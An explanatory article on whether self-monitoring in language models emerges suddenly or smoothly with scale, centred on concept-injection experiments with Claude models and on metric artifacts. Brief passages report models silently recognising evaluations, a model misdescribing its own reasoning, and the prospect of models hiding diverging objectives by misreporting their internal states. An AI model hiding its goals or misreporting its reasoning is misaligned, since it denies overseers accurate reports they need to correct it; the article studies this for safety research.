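# Does self-monitoring in language models appear suddenly or grow smoothly with scale?

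## What self-monitoring is and what "sudden" could mean

Self-monitoring is a large language model's ability to register facts about its own internal state or likely performance, and to act on those facts or report them. Psychologists call the corresponding human ability metacognition, which *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) divides into monitoring one's own thinking and controlling it. Introspection is a narrower form of self-monitoring in which the report depends causally on the internal state it describes. Researchers disagree about how much of either ability language models have. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran a year's worth of experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller also noted that outsiders cannot directly test the most plausible candidates, which are closed commercial models.

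In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted known concepts in the internal activity of nine of Anthropic's closed Claude models and asked each model whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest and most capable of the nine, noticed and named the concept on about a fifth of trials at the best settings. The others did so less often or hardly at all. The two Opus models may have crossed a threshold, or they may have continued a gradual improvement that had already begun in the older models.

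### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers to compute which token is likely to come next. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called activations, which depend on the text and hold the results of the computation so far. The parameters are a separate set of numbers, fixed by training, that determine how each layer transforms the activations it receives. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, so an "8B" model has eight billion.

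After the last layer, the model converts its activations into logits, one raw score for every token it could produce next. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to be produced. A model that answers "no" still has a logit for "yes", and the gap between the two can be wide or narrow.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and describes itself in a certain way. Post-training can hide an ability as well as create one, since an assistant that has learned to deny having thoughts may answer "no" whatever its activations contain. Lindsey saw signs of this. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and variants post-trained against refusals did better.

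For open models, "scale" can mean a published parameter count. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of the Claude models, so comparisons among them have to use release date or general ability as a proxy for scale, and models that differ in either also differ in many other ways.

### How concept injection works

Concept injection starts with a recipe for turning a word into a pattern of activations. Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, and recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply began. He did the same for 100 other words and took the average. Subtracting the average removes what all such requests have in common and leaves a list of numbers, a vector, that stands for the one word. If a(w) is the activation for word w and ā is the average, the concept vector is

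v = a(w) − ā.

To inject the concept, the experimenter adds a multiple of this vector to the model's activations h at the same layer, so that h becomes h + αv. The multiplier α is the injection strength. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread throughout each model, using vectors for 50 words such as "dust" and "algorithms".

The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half the trials, then asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues through the reply. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the reply, which must be coherent, say yes (detection), and name the right concept (identification). The reply must also report noticing something before the injected word appears in the text, because otherwise the model could have worked out the answer by reading its own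 output. Because the test requires all of this, counting only "yes" answers could give a rate higher than one in five.

For the model to notice an injected concept, the injection strength has to fall within a certain range. At low strengths, Opus 4.1 typically reported nothing unusual. At high strengths, the concept dominated the reply. With "vegetables" injected, for example, the model said that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

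To interpret how often a model reports noticing an injection, we also need to know how often it does so when there was none. Sham trials, which use the same question without an injection, measure this. The hit rate is the share of injection trials on which the model reports noticing something, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for sham trials. A model with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 58% barely distinguishes the two kinds of trial, whereas a model with rates of 20% and 0% does distinguish them, though it misses most injections. None of the Claude models in public use gave a false alarm in 100 sham trials.

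Sham trials can't rule out the possibility that adding a vector could make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. This affirmative bias would raise the hit rate and leave the false-alarm rate at zero, because no vector is added on sham trials. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The rate of "yes" answers did not rise.

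### Four forms of self-monitoring

Noticing an internal change is one form of self-monitoring. Another is knowing whether one's own answer is right. Experimenters can test this without altering the model's activations. They collect its answers along with some measure of confidence, and check whether confidence is higher on the correct ones.

A model may also be able to predict its own behaviour. To test this, the experimenter asks what it would do in some situation, then puts it in that situation and compares its answer with what it does. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models predict their own behaviour better than peer models predict it, which suggests that they use information outsiders lack. Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling rather than introspection, because it concerns what a model tends to do and need not involve its state when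 it is asked.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a borderline case of self-monitoring. The cues are in the prompt, and an attentive human reader could notice many of them too, but the model can recognise the test without saying so. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate activations into sentences. They used it to find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated.

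There is no strong reason to expect these abilities to grow together, and they may not even use the same mechanisms. Opus 4.1 was best at noticing injected concepts when the injection came about two thirds of the way through its layers. In a different experiment, Lindsey inserted a word into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. Injecting that word's concept beforehand could make the model accept the word as intended, but only at a layer slightly past halfway, not at the two-thirds layer.

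Trends with size also differ. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' responses under different framings. By its measure, evaluation awareness appeared only in Qwen models (an open family from the Chinese company Alibaba) with roughly 30 billion parameters or more. Confidence can show the opposite trend, as Liu and colleagues report that in some families the smallest reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, separate their right answers from their wrong ones better than larger ones do.

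General ability is also a poor predictor of self-monitoring. In *AwarenessBench* (2026), a battery of tests of cognitive functions, scores on two of the functions tend to fall as overall awareness rises. The overall scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B also differ by 24.2 points, although the two models have nearly the same rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between rival answers. A claim that "self-monitoring emerges with scale" therefore needs to specify which form of self-monitoring is meant.

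### When a self-report counts as introspection

Language models talk fluently about themselves, but they could be imitating the human introspection in their training text, so their fluency is not evidence of self-monitoring. Lindsey sets four criteria that a model's description of its own state must meet to demonstrate what he calls introspective awareness.

*Accuracy* requires the description to be true. Scientific American reported that Claude failed to meet this requirement on a simple arithmetic problem. Claude described solving it by the method taught in school, but researchers looking inside the network saw a quite different process.

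*Grounding* requires the description to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training. Concept injection tests grounding directly, because the experimenter sets the state and checks whether the report changes with it.

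*Internality* excludes cases where a model detects its own state by reading the text it has written. For example, if an injection makes a model keep returning to one topic, the model may detect the pattern after a few sentences, but any other reader could too.

*Metacognitive representation* is the hardest of the four to establish. The model must register a fact about its state, something like "there is a thought about love here", rather than simply convert the state into words. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model could begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" without recognizing anything. Lindsey asks a yes-or-no question to rule this out. "Yes" is not the injected word, so the model needs some further step to get from the injection to the answer.

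He treats this as only indirect evidence, and critics doubt that it is even that. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a rule could reliably detect injections by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow too large, without monitoring anything in the intended sense.

Lindsey's definition also allows a model to have introspective awareness of only some parts of its state, or only in certain contexts. Models could acquire such an ability piecemeal, with no single date or size at which they gained it.

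### Three meanings of "sudden"

"Sudden" may mean that larger models have a *new mechanism* that smaller ones lack, such as a circuit that compares activations with those expected from the context. It may mean a *steep rise*, in which a continuous measure of the ability increases quickly over a narrow range of model sizes. Or it may mean an *unforeseen rise*, which nobody could have predicted from smaller models. The usual idea of a threshold combines all three, but each can occur without the others.

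A new mechanism could appear without a sudden change in the detection score. Small models might detect injections by a crude cue, such as unusually large activations, and large models by a true comparison with the context. If the comparison took over just as the crude cue reached its limit, the score could keep rising along the same straight line, and extrapolating from smaller models would have predicted the large models' scores.

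A score can rise steeply even if the rise is predictable and involves no new mechanism. For example, suppose 50 on a graded score means guessing, the smallest model scores 51, and the margin over guessing doubles each time the number of parameters doubles, giving 52, 54, 58, 66 and 82. More than half of the total rise comes in the last step. Someone with the first four scores could still have forecast the last two, and one mechanism growing stronger could account for all six.

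Measured detection can even jump without any change to the network. Kulveit (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, added accurate information about AI introspection to the prompt of a single 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. Because only the prompt changed, this result is not evidence about trends with scale. But it shows how two models with equal underlying ability could score very differently if one needed more prompting than the other.

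A rise can also be gradual and still be unforeseen. If a score rises by three points per generation, but each change in post-training moves it by five points in either direction, the trend is gradual but hard to forecast. Missing data can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues note that the association between size and metacognitive ability rests on few data points, which come either from models below nine billion parameters or from large proprietary models of undisclosed size. Even if ability rose smoothly between those groups, the rise would surprise someone who had seen only the smaller models, so "sudden" in this sense describes the forecaster's evidence at least as much as the model.

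Each meaning requires different evidence. To establish a new mechanism, researchers have to find the parts of the network that produce the ability, show that disabling them removes it, and show that smaller models lack them. To establish a steep rise, they need many checkpoints (saved models that each supply one point on the trend), close together in size and scored with partial credit. To establish an unforeseen rise, they have to make a serious forecast from the smaller models and see it fail. The gap between Opus 4.1 and the older Claude models doesn't establish any of the three, because it comes from a handful of models of unknown size, scored pass or fail. The older dispute over whether language models have "emergent abilities" centres on the same sort of data.

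### What depends on the answer

Developers and users would like to ask a model whether it is sure, why it did something, or whether it thinks it is in a test. Lindsey told VentureBeat that, for now, "you should not trust models when they tell you about their reasoning". If self-monitoring grows smoothly, developers can measure how reliable the answers are at each step and gradually trust them more. If it jumps, the reliability of a new model's answers would be hard to predict from earlier models.

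The way self-monitoring appears also affects how much warning developers get. Lindsey observes that a model with real access to its own states might recognise where its objectives diverge from those its developers intended, and learn to conceal this by misreporting those states. He suggests that interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models, may then have to concentrate on "lie detectors" for self-reports. Those take time to build. Developers would have some of that time if smaller models had shown signs of a steep rise, or if a new mechanism started out weak. They would have very little if the rise was unforeseen, because they would discover the ability in a model they had already trained.

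## How scoring and sparse sampling can turn a smooth trend into a jump

The dispute over emergent abilities began with arithmetic and exam questions. Small models scored near zero, a few large ones scored well, and researchers disagreed about how ability changed between those sizes.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They collected published results and plotted scores against the computation used in training. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences,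 even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design might be at fault, but Google's PaLM, with the same basic design and 540 billion parameters, later scored well above chance.

One ability on the list is a form of self-monitoring, in which a model proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that it is true. In a family of Anthropic models, only the one with 52 billion parameters did better with this method than with the usual one, which compares the probabilities of the answer options. This shows only that one technique overtook another at that size, and the smaller models may still have had some information about which of their answers were right.

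Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring contributed to the jumps. An exact-match score gives a long answer no credit unless every token is right, which can hide steady improvement. They also measured cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to each correct token. Lower values are better. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, cross-entropy improved among small models whose ordinary scores were still near chance. Even so, they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

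In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, went further and argued that the choice of metric could produce such jumps on its own. Their model starts from a cross-entropy that falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting a single token right is then

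p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer has L tokens and errors on different tokens are independent, the probability of getting all of it right is about p(N)^L. With five tokens, this is still only 3% when p has reached one half. Counting the wrong tokens instead gives about L(1 − p(N)), which falls in step with the rise in p.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact-match scoring, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits seemed to appear suddenly. When they rescored the same outputs by how many token edits would correct them, the improvement became smooth. When they generated many more test questions, every model scored above chance even on exact match, so the original tests had been too small to detect the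 weaker models' successes.

Published results on BIG-Bench supported the same conclusion. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. In a separate, hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, exact match and a pass-or-fail multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases. For LaMDA, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options, and the jumps disappeared. They also created a jump where nobody had reported one, using small networks that compress and rebuild images. The networks' errors shrank steadily as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted only the images with an error below some cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

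These experiments show that scoring can produce a jump, but not that it produced every jump on record. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly said they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps that changing the metric did not remove. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on one mixture of English and Chinese text and compared them by pretraining loss, which is cross-entropy averaged over the training text, rather than by size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of maths word problems, models did no better than guessing until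 their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions with continuous metrics. The probability that a model gave to the correct option had the same tipping point. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but the researchers showed that this meant little, because the models scored no better than 0.75 until their loss reached the threshold. A model can get 0.75 by ignoring the question and giving all four options equal probability.

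So a continuous metric does not always produce a smooth curve. But Du and colleagues found a bend more than a jump, since scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. Models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same scores, so the threshold was not tied to a particular size, and a smaller model could in principle reach it by training on more text.

### Smooth averages and abrupt training runs

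Most of these graphs had one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained hundreds of small models per size from different random seeds, which set a network's initial parameters and the order of its training examples. In one experiment, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes they fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of models in the successful group rose gradually with size.

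When researchers train only one model per size, the same gradual change can look like a jump or a smooth trend, depending on which seeds they use. It looks like a jump when one model comes from the unsuccessful group and the next size up comes from the successful one. Better scoring doesn't solve this, because the two groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error. There was also a real threshold, since the successful group appeared abruptly once networks had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer. However, most models succeeded only at much larger sizes.

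They found a similar split in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They randomized its last attention layer and its output layer, then retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the retrained models scored near zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they had not learned to answer in multiple-choice format. The others used the right format and scored 25% or more. Versions with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around chance or better. Part of what looks like an emerging ability can therefore be the ability to answer in the required format. This could also matter for concept injection, where a model has to give a particular kind of report.

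Nobody has published 80 training runs of a frontier model, and it is unknown whether self-monitoring divides into two groups in this way. If it does, a large difference between two released models could be partly due to chance.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a network when an ability appears. They examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, an open family of models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. At the same point, several attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, went from drawing on all of those tokens about equally to concentrating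 on the relevant ones. Copying the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads into the checkpoint just before the jump recovered most of the later performance.

This is good evidence for a new mechanism, and it comes from a continuous measure and an intervention inside the network. But the abrupt change happened during training. How early and how often models learned the pattern varied with size. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while all ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters solved the repetition task. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes during training, which appeared at the same time in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

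*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews evidence for and against sharp transitions. Sun and Wang compared 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition with size on any of them. Gu and colleagues found sharp transitions when models had to memorize facts from invented biographies, and the transitions remained when the researchers measured loss. The two results are compatible because Sun and Wang pooled models from many families. If each family had a threshold at a different size, the pooled curve would still be smooth.

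The artifact argument therefore explains some reported jumps but not others. Applying it to self-monitoring requires working out how much each source of error could distort the results.

### Joint criteria

The numbers in this example and the next two are invented. Suppose a reply counts as a success only if it meets four conditions, as in Lindsey's concept injection study. If a model meets each condition with probability q, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability q⁴. If q is 0.3, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.8 in four models of increasing size, their success rates are about 1%, 6%, 20% and 41%. The smallest model scores close to zero even though it meets each condition on 30% of trials.

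The four conditions are unlikely to be independent in a real experiment. A model that correctly names an injected concept has usually also said that it noticed one. If all four conditions were always met or missed together, the success rate would be q, with no distortion. The distortion in a real experiment probably lies between these extremes, and estimating it requires scoring each condition separately.

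Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, measured an effect of this kind in real models. They started from a gap in the explanation based on cross-entropy. Under greedy decoding, where a model always outputs its top-ranked token, what matters is whether the correct token ranks first. A correct token with a probability of 0.28 may rank first or third, depending on its competitors. Yue and colleagues therefore measured how often the correct token was among the top k, a figure they call RBP_k, in 24 models from four families. For k up to about 100, −log RBP_k fell with model size S as a power law, S^(−α), and the fit was about as close as for cross-entropy. If a task requires N such tokens in a row, and they are independent, the probability of success is

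(RBP_k)^N ≈ exp(−C·N·S^(−α)),

where C is a constant. This gives an S-shaped curve that resembles published cases of emergence.

On the usual graph with a logarithmic size axis, a larger N moves the curve given by Yue and colleagues' formula towards larger models without making it steeper, although they write that a larger N sharpens the transition. The steepest possible rise is about 0.85α per tenfold increase in model size. Their fitted α for greedy decoding on ordinary web text was about 0.06, which limits the rise to about five percentage points per tenfold increase.

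Real jumps have been much steeper than that. Berti and colleagues cite accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. Fitting the same formula to these scores requires an α of roughly 0.8 between the first two models and 0.9 between the last two. These values are close, so one smooth curve comes near all three scores. But the models must have improved at addition far faster than at predicting text in general. All-or-nothing scoring hid the early part of that improvement, but the steepness came mostly from how quickly the models improved at addition.

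### A strict criterion

A model can also have information about an injection and still answer "no". Psychologists separate these two things with signal detection theory. The theory assumes that every trial produces some amount of internal evidence, which varies at random around an average, and that an injection raises the average. Sensitivity, written d′, is the size of this increase in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the model starts to say "yes". If the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread on both kinds of trial, then

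d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Suppose that four models have a d′ of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.16, and that all of them say "yes" only when the evidence is at least 3 standard deviations above the average for sham trials. Their hit rates are about 0.6%, 2%, 7% and 20%. With a looser criterion, the same four models look very different:

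| d′ | Hit rate, criterion at 3 | Hit rate, criterion at 1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 31% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 2% | 50% | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 7% | 69% | 0.86 |
| 2.16 | 20% | 88% | 0.94 |

The last column gives the AUROC, the chance that a random injection trial gets a higher graded score than a random sham trial. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUROC does not depend on the criterion, but calculating it requires a graded score for each trial, such as the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no". The weakest model is already above 0.5, and the AUROC rises fairly evenly from one model to the next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general principle that if a benchmark reports only how often a continuous score exceeds a threshold, the reported figure can change sharply even when the distribution of scores changes smoothly.

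A change in the criterion can produce a jump even when sensitivity stays the same. Suppose post-training lowers the criterion from 3 to 1 in the model with a d′ of 1. Its hit rate rises from 2% to 50%, although it tells the two kinds of trial apart no better than before. Its false-alarm rate also rises, from about 0.1% to 16%, so the change would show up in sham trials.

### Too few models and too few trials

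For the third example, suppose that success follows a logistic curve, a standard S-shape, in the logarithm of model size:

success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−3(x − 10.5))), where x = log₁₀(number of parameters).

The smooth curve has a slope of 3 per tenfold increase in size and a midpoint of 10^10.5, or about 32 billion parameters. Models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters succeed on about 1%, 14% and 74% of trials. These three scores would fit equally well with an ability that stays at 14% until some size between 8 and 70 billion and then jumps to 74%. Testing models with 14 and 32 billion parameters would help to distinguish the two, because the smooth curve predicts 26% and 50%, while a step predicts 14% or 74% at each. More models can only narrow the range in which a step could occur, since a very steep rise between two neighbouring sizes would still be possible.

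A test with n questions can only measure success rates in steps of 1/n, which Schaeffer and colleagues call its resolution. A score of zero is especially easy to misread, because the true success rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n with 95% confidence. Zero successes in 50 trials are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and zero in 1,000 trials with up to about 0.3%.

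With 50 trials each, the two weakest models in the strict-criterion example would score zero about 73% and 32% of the time. A graph of the four models could easily show 0%, 0%, 6% and 20%, and a reader might conclude that the ability first appeared in the third model. Ruling out a hit rate of 0.6% takes about 500 trials without a success.

The same bound applies to false alarms. A model with a 20% hit rate and no false alarms in 100 sham trials could have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 3%. If the hit rate is exact, its d′ is at least 1.04, but it could be much higher, because z goes to minus infinity as the false-alarm rate approaches zero. Two models with the same hit rate and no observed false alarms may therefore differ widely in sensitivity.

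### What a smooth curve leaves open

A new mechanism can lie behind a smooth curve. For example, an average over many abrupt changes can be smooth if they happen at different times. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis of this kind from Michaud and colleagues, in which language models learn many separate subtasks and larger models learn more of them. In Zhao and colleagues' retrained Qwen models, training loss varied smoothly across seeds while loss on the exam questions formed clusters. Berti and colleagues adopt Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's view that researchers cannot tell from any performance curve whether an ability is emergent, and need to identify an internal mechanism that explains the behaviour.

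Metrics can also hide a break. Berti and colleagues object that counting token edits is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues switched to a logarithmic vertical axis for their larger test sets, which makes a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look modest. Finally, they dispute the BIG-Bench analysis's numerical definition of emergence. It divides the total change in score by the typical change between neighbouring models and requires a result above 100, but four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5, well below that threshold.

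The AUROC also changes little near its maximum, even when sensitivity changes a lot. If d′ doubled from 3 to 6, the AUROC would rise only from 0.98 to almost exactly 1. Researchers who can choose among many metrics after seeing the data can usually find one that favours their view. BIG-Bench alone has tens of thousands of combinations of task, metric and model family, and Schaeffer and colleagues warn that some would show a jump by chance. Choosing the metric in advance and reporting d′ alongside the AUROC would largely guard against these problems.

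Sometimes the yes-or-no outcome is also what people care about. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. If a developer wants a model to report tampering with its activations, a slightly higher logit for "yes" is no use while the answer is still "no". In the strict-criterion example, the rise in hit rate from 0.6% to 20% would matter to that developer, even though sensitivity grew steadily. The graded score would have made the rise less surprising. Someone who had seen the AUROC go from 0.64 to 0.76 to 0.86 would have expected the next model to do better still, but would have had little reason to expect this from only one or two hits in 50 trials.

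## The comparison of nine Claude models

The best-known evidence for a jump in self-monitoring is Lindsey's comparison of nine Claude models, first published in October 2025. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best at noticing injected concepts, which he took as a sign that general improvements in model intelligence help introspection. But he also ran three other experiments on the nine models, and the trend differs from one experiment to the next.

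### The models

Anthropic releases Claude in three tiers: Haiku (the smallest and fastest), Sonnet, and Opus (the most capable). The nine models, from newest to oldest, were Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 3.7, the newer version of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, Sonnet 3 and Haiku 3. Lindsey notes that this is also roughly their order of capability. The main exception is Opus 3, which beats the 3.5 models in some areas, so its place on a trend line depends on whether the models are ordered by release date or capability.

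He also tested unreleased "helpful-only" variants. Each starts from the same pretrained network as a public model, but Anthropic post-trained it to avoid refusals, with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. Any difference between a public model and its variant must therefore come from post-training. He also tested some base models, which have had no post-training.

### Noticing an injected concept

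Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and injection strength, and picked the concept at random from his list of 50 words. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4, is one of the nine models. Its instructions were lenient about wording and allowed, for example, "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the injected word. But a model that denied noticing anything and then corrected itself failed the trial.

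Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials (ten out of 50) at its best layer, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well. Opus 4 did about as well. Some of the older models also succeeded, but at lower rates. This result looks like a jump because Opus 4 and 4.1 stand out, while success among the older models did not strongly follow capability.

Some of the failures suggest that the score leaves out relevant information. When "ocean" was injected, the model denied detecting an injected thought and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey counts this as a clear failure to demonstrate awareness, but allows that something like an impulse to refuse could have masked that awareness. In another case, with the injection at a later layer, the model said its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", broke off, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.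 The model also missed some concepts at strengths high enough for it to notice others, so weak injections don't explain all the misses.

The kind of vector mattered too. Opus 4.1 was best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", though it had some success with every category Lindsey tried, including countries, verbs and famous people. Random vectors worked less well, and the model detected only nine in 100 even when he made them as large as a concept vector at strength 8. Concept vectors with their signs reversed worked about as well as the originals at strength 4. For both random and reversed vectors, the words the model named, such as "Pennsylvania" and "mirror", had no discernible pattern. The model may have detected a vector but made up the concept, which is a reason to score detection and identification separately.

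The results changed when Lindsey asked some models "What are you thinking about?" or "What's going on in your mind?" and counted how often they answered that they were thinking about the injected concept. Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 gave that answer much more often than the rest. The apparent threshold therefore lies between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on the original question, but between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 on the simpler ones. The simpler questions are also weaker tests, because a model could answer them correctly just by being more likely to mention the concept.

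He also asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining that a thought might be injected. It said yes on 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. Only two of the 50 replies on injection trials showed signs that the model recognised the concept. On the original question, its d′ is at least about 1, even though a hit there also requires naming the concept correctly. A good part of its success may therefore depend on having the experiment explained.

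Another variant tested whether the model answered "yes" only because that let it mention a concept it was already inclined to mention. Lindsey told Opus 4.1 to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then mention the concept whichever answer it gave, but it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

### Three other experiments on the same models

The table compares the four experiments. The first three use each model's best setting.

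| Experiment | Score | Trend across the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an injected concept | Share of trials that meet all four conditions | Opus 4 and 4.1 reach about 20%; the others score lower and do not follow capability |
| Telling an injected concept from text | Share of trials with both the concept and the sentence right | All score well above the 10% chance level; Opus 4 and 4.1 are best |
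| Disowning an inserted word | Largest fall in the rate of disowning it | Largest in Opus 4 and 4.1; above zero in many others |
| Holding a word in mind | Similarity between activations and the word's vector | Present in all; older models usually show a larger gap between "think" and "don't think" |

In the second experiment, the model read an ordinary sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" while Lindsey injected an unrelated concept, such as bread, at the sentence's tokens. One prompt asked which word the model thought about while reading, and a separate prompt asked it to repeat the sentence. The grader picked the word closest to the model's answer from a list of ten, so guessing would score 10%. This is a much easier test of self-monitoring than the first, because the injection only has to influence the model's choice of word without disrupting its reading of the sentence.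 The model doesn't have to notice anything unusual. Lindsey says the result is not particularly surprising. Removing "Answer immediately" from the prompt substantially reduced the Opus models' scores.

In the third experiment, Lindsey inserted a word into the model's response and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually said it was an accident. He measured how much less often they did so when he had injected the word's concept beforehand, while they were reading the sentence. He compared this with trials with no injection or trials with an unrelated concept, whichever had the lower rate of disowning the word. Injecting the concept after the inserted word had no similar effect in Opus 4.1, which suggests the model was checking the word against its earlier activations. Because the score is a difference between two rates, it can register a small effect in a model that still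 disowns the word most of the time.

In the fourth experiment, Lindsey told the model to write out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He then measured how closely its activations on that sentence matched the word's concept vector. In every model, the match was above baseline when the model was told to think about the word, and stronger than when it was told not to. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction.

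This last result could be read as progress or decline. Older and less capable models typically showed a larger gap between the two instructions, which looks like better control. But in all the Claude 3 models, the word was still present at the final layer, where activations feed directly into the output. In newer models such as Opus 4.1, it had faded to baseline by then. Lindsey suggests that the older models had something closer to an urge to say the word, while the newer ones could represent it silently. He also doubts that the task requires introspection as he defines it.

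Only the first experiment suggests a threshold. It also has the strictest scoring, and requiring several conditions at once can keep weak models' scores near zero, as the q⁴ example showed. But the scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the four tasks make different demands. To separate the effect of the scoring from that of the tasks, Lindsey would have to score the first experiment with partial credit in all nine models, or score the second as strictly as the first.

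Opus 4 and 4.1 came out ahead in three of the experiments. If all nine models were equally good, the chance that these two would take the top two places in any one experiment would be 1 in 36. But Opus 4.1 is an update of Opus 4, so the two are not really independent. If they are counted as one model out of eight, the chance of it coming first is 1 in 8. Leading in three experiments makes luck less likely, though not by as much as if the experiments were unrelated. The results are reasonable evidence that the Opus 4 models have some advantage, but they give much less information about how the ability grew in earlier models.

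### How certain the gap is

The Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33% for ten successes in 50 trials, and an upper limit of about 7% for zero successes in 50. A model with ten successes therefore almost certainly has a higher true rate than a model with none. If their true rates were equal, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.001 by Fisher's exact test.

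A model with a few successes is harder to distinguish from the leaders. If another Claude model had succeeded three times in 50, the same test would give a probability of 0.07, which most researchers would not treat as a reliable difference. With two successes, it would be 0.03. So 50 trials are enough to distinguish Opus 4.1 from a model that never succeeds, but too few to measure the difference in success rate between it and a model that occasionally does. Measuring that difference is necessary to tell a jump from a steep but continuous rise.

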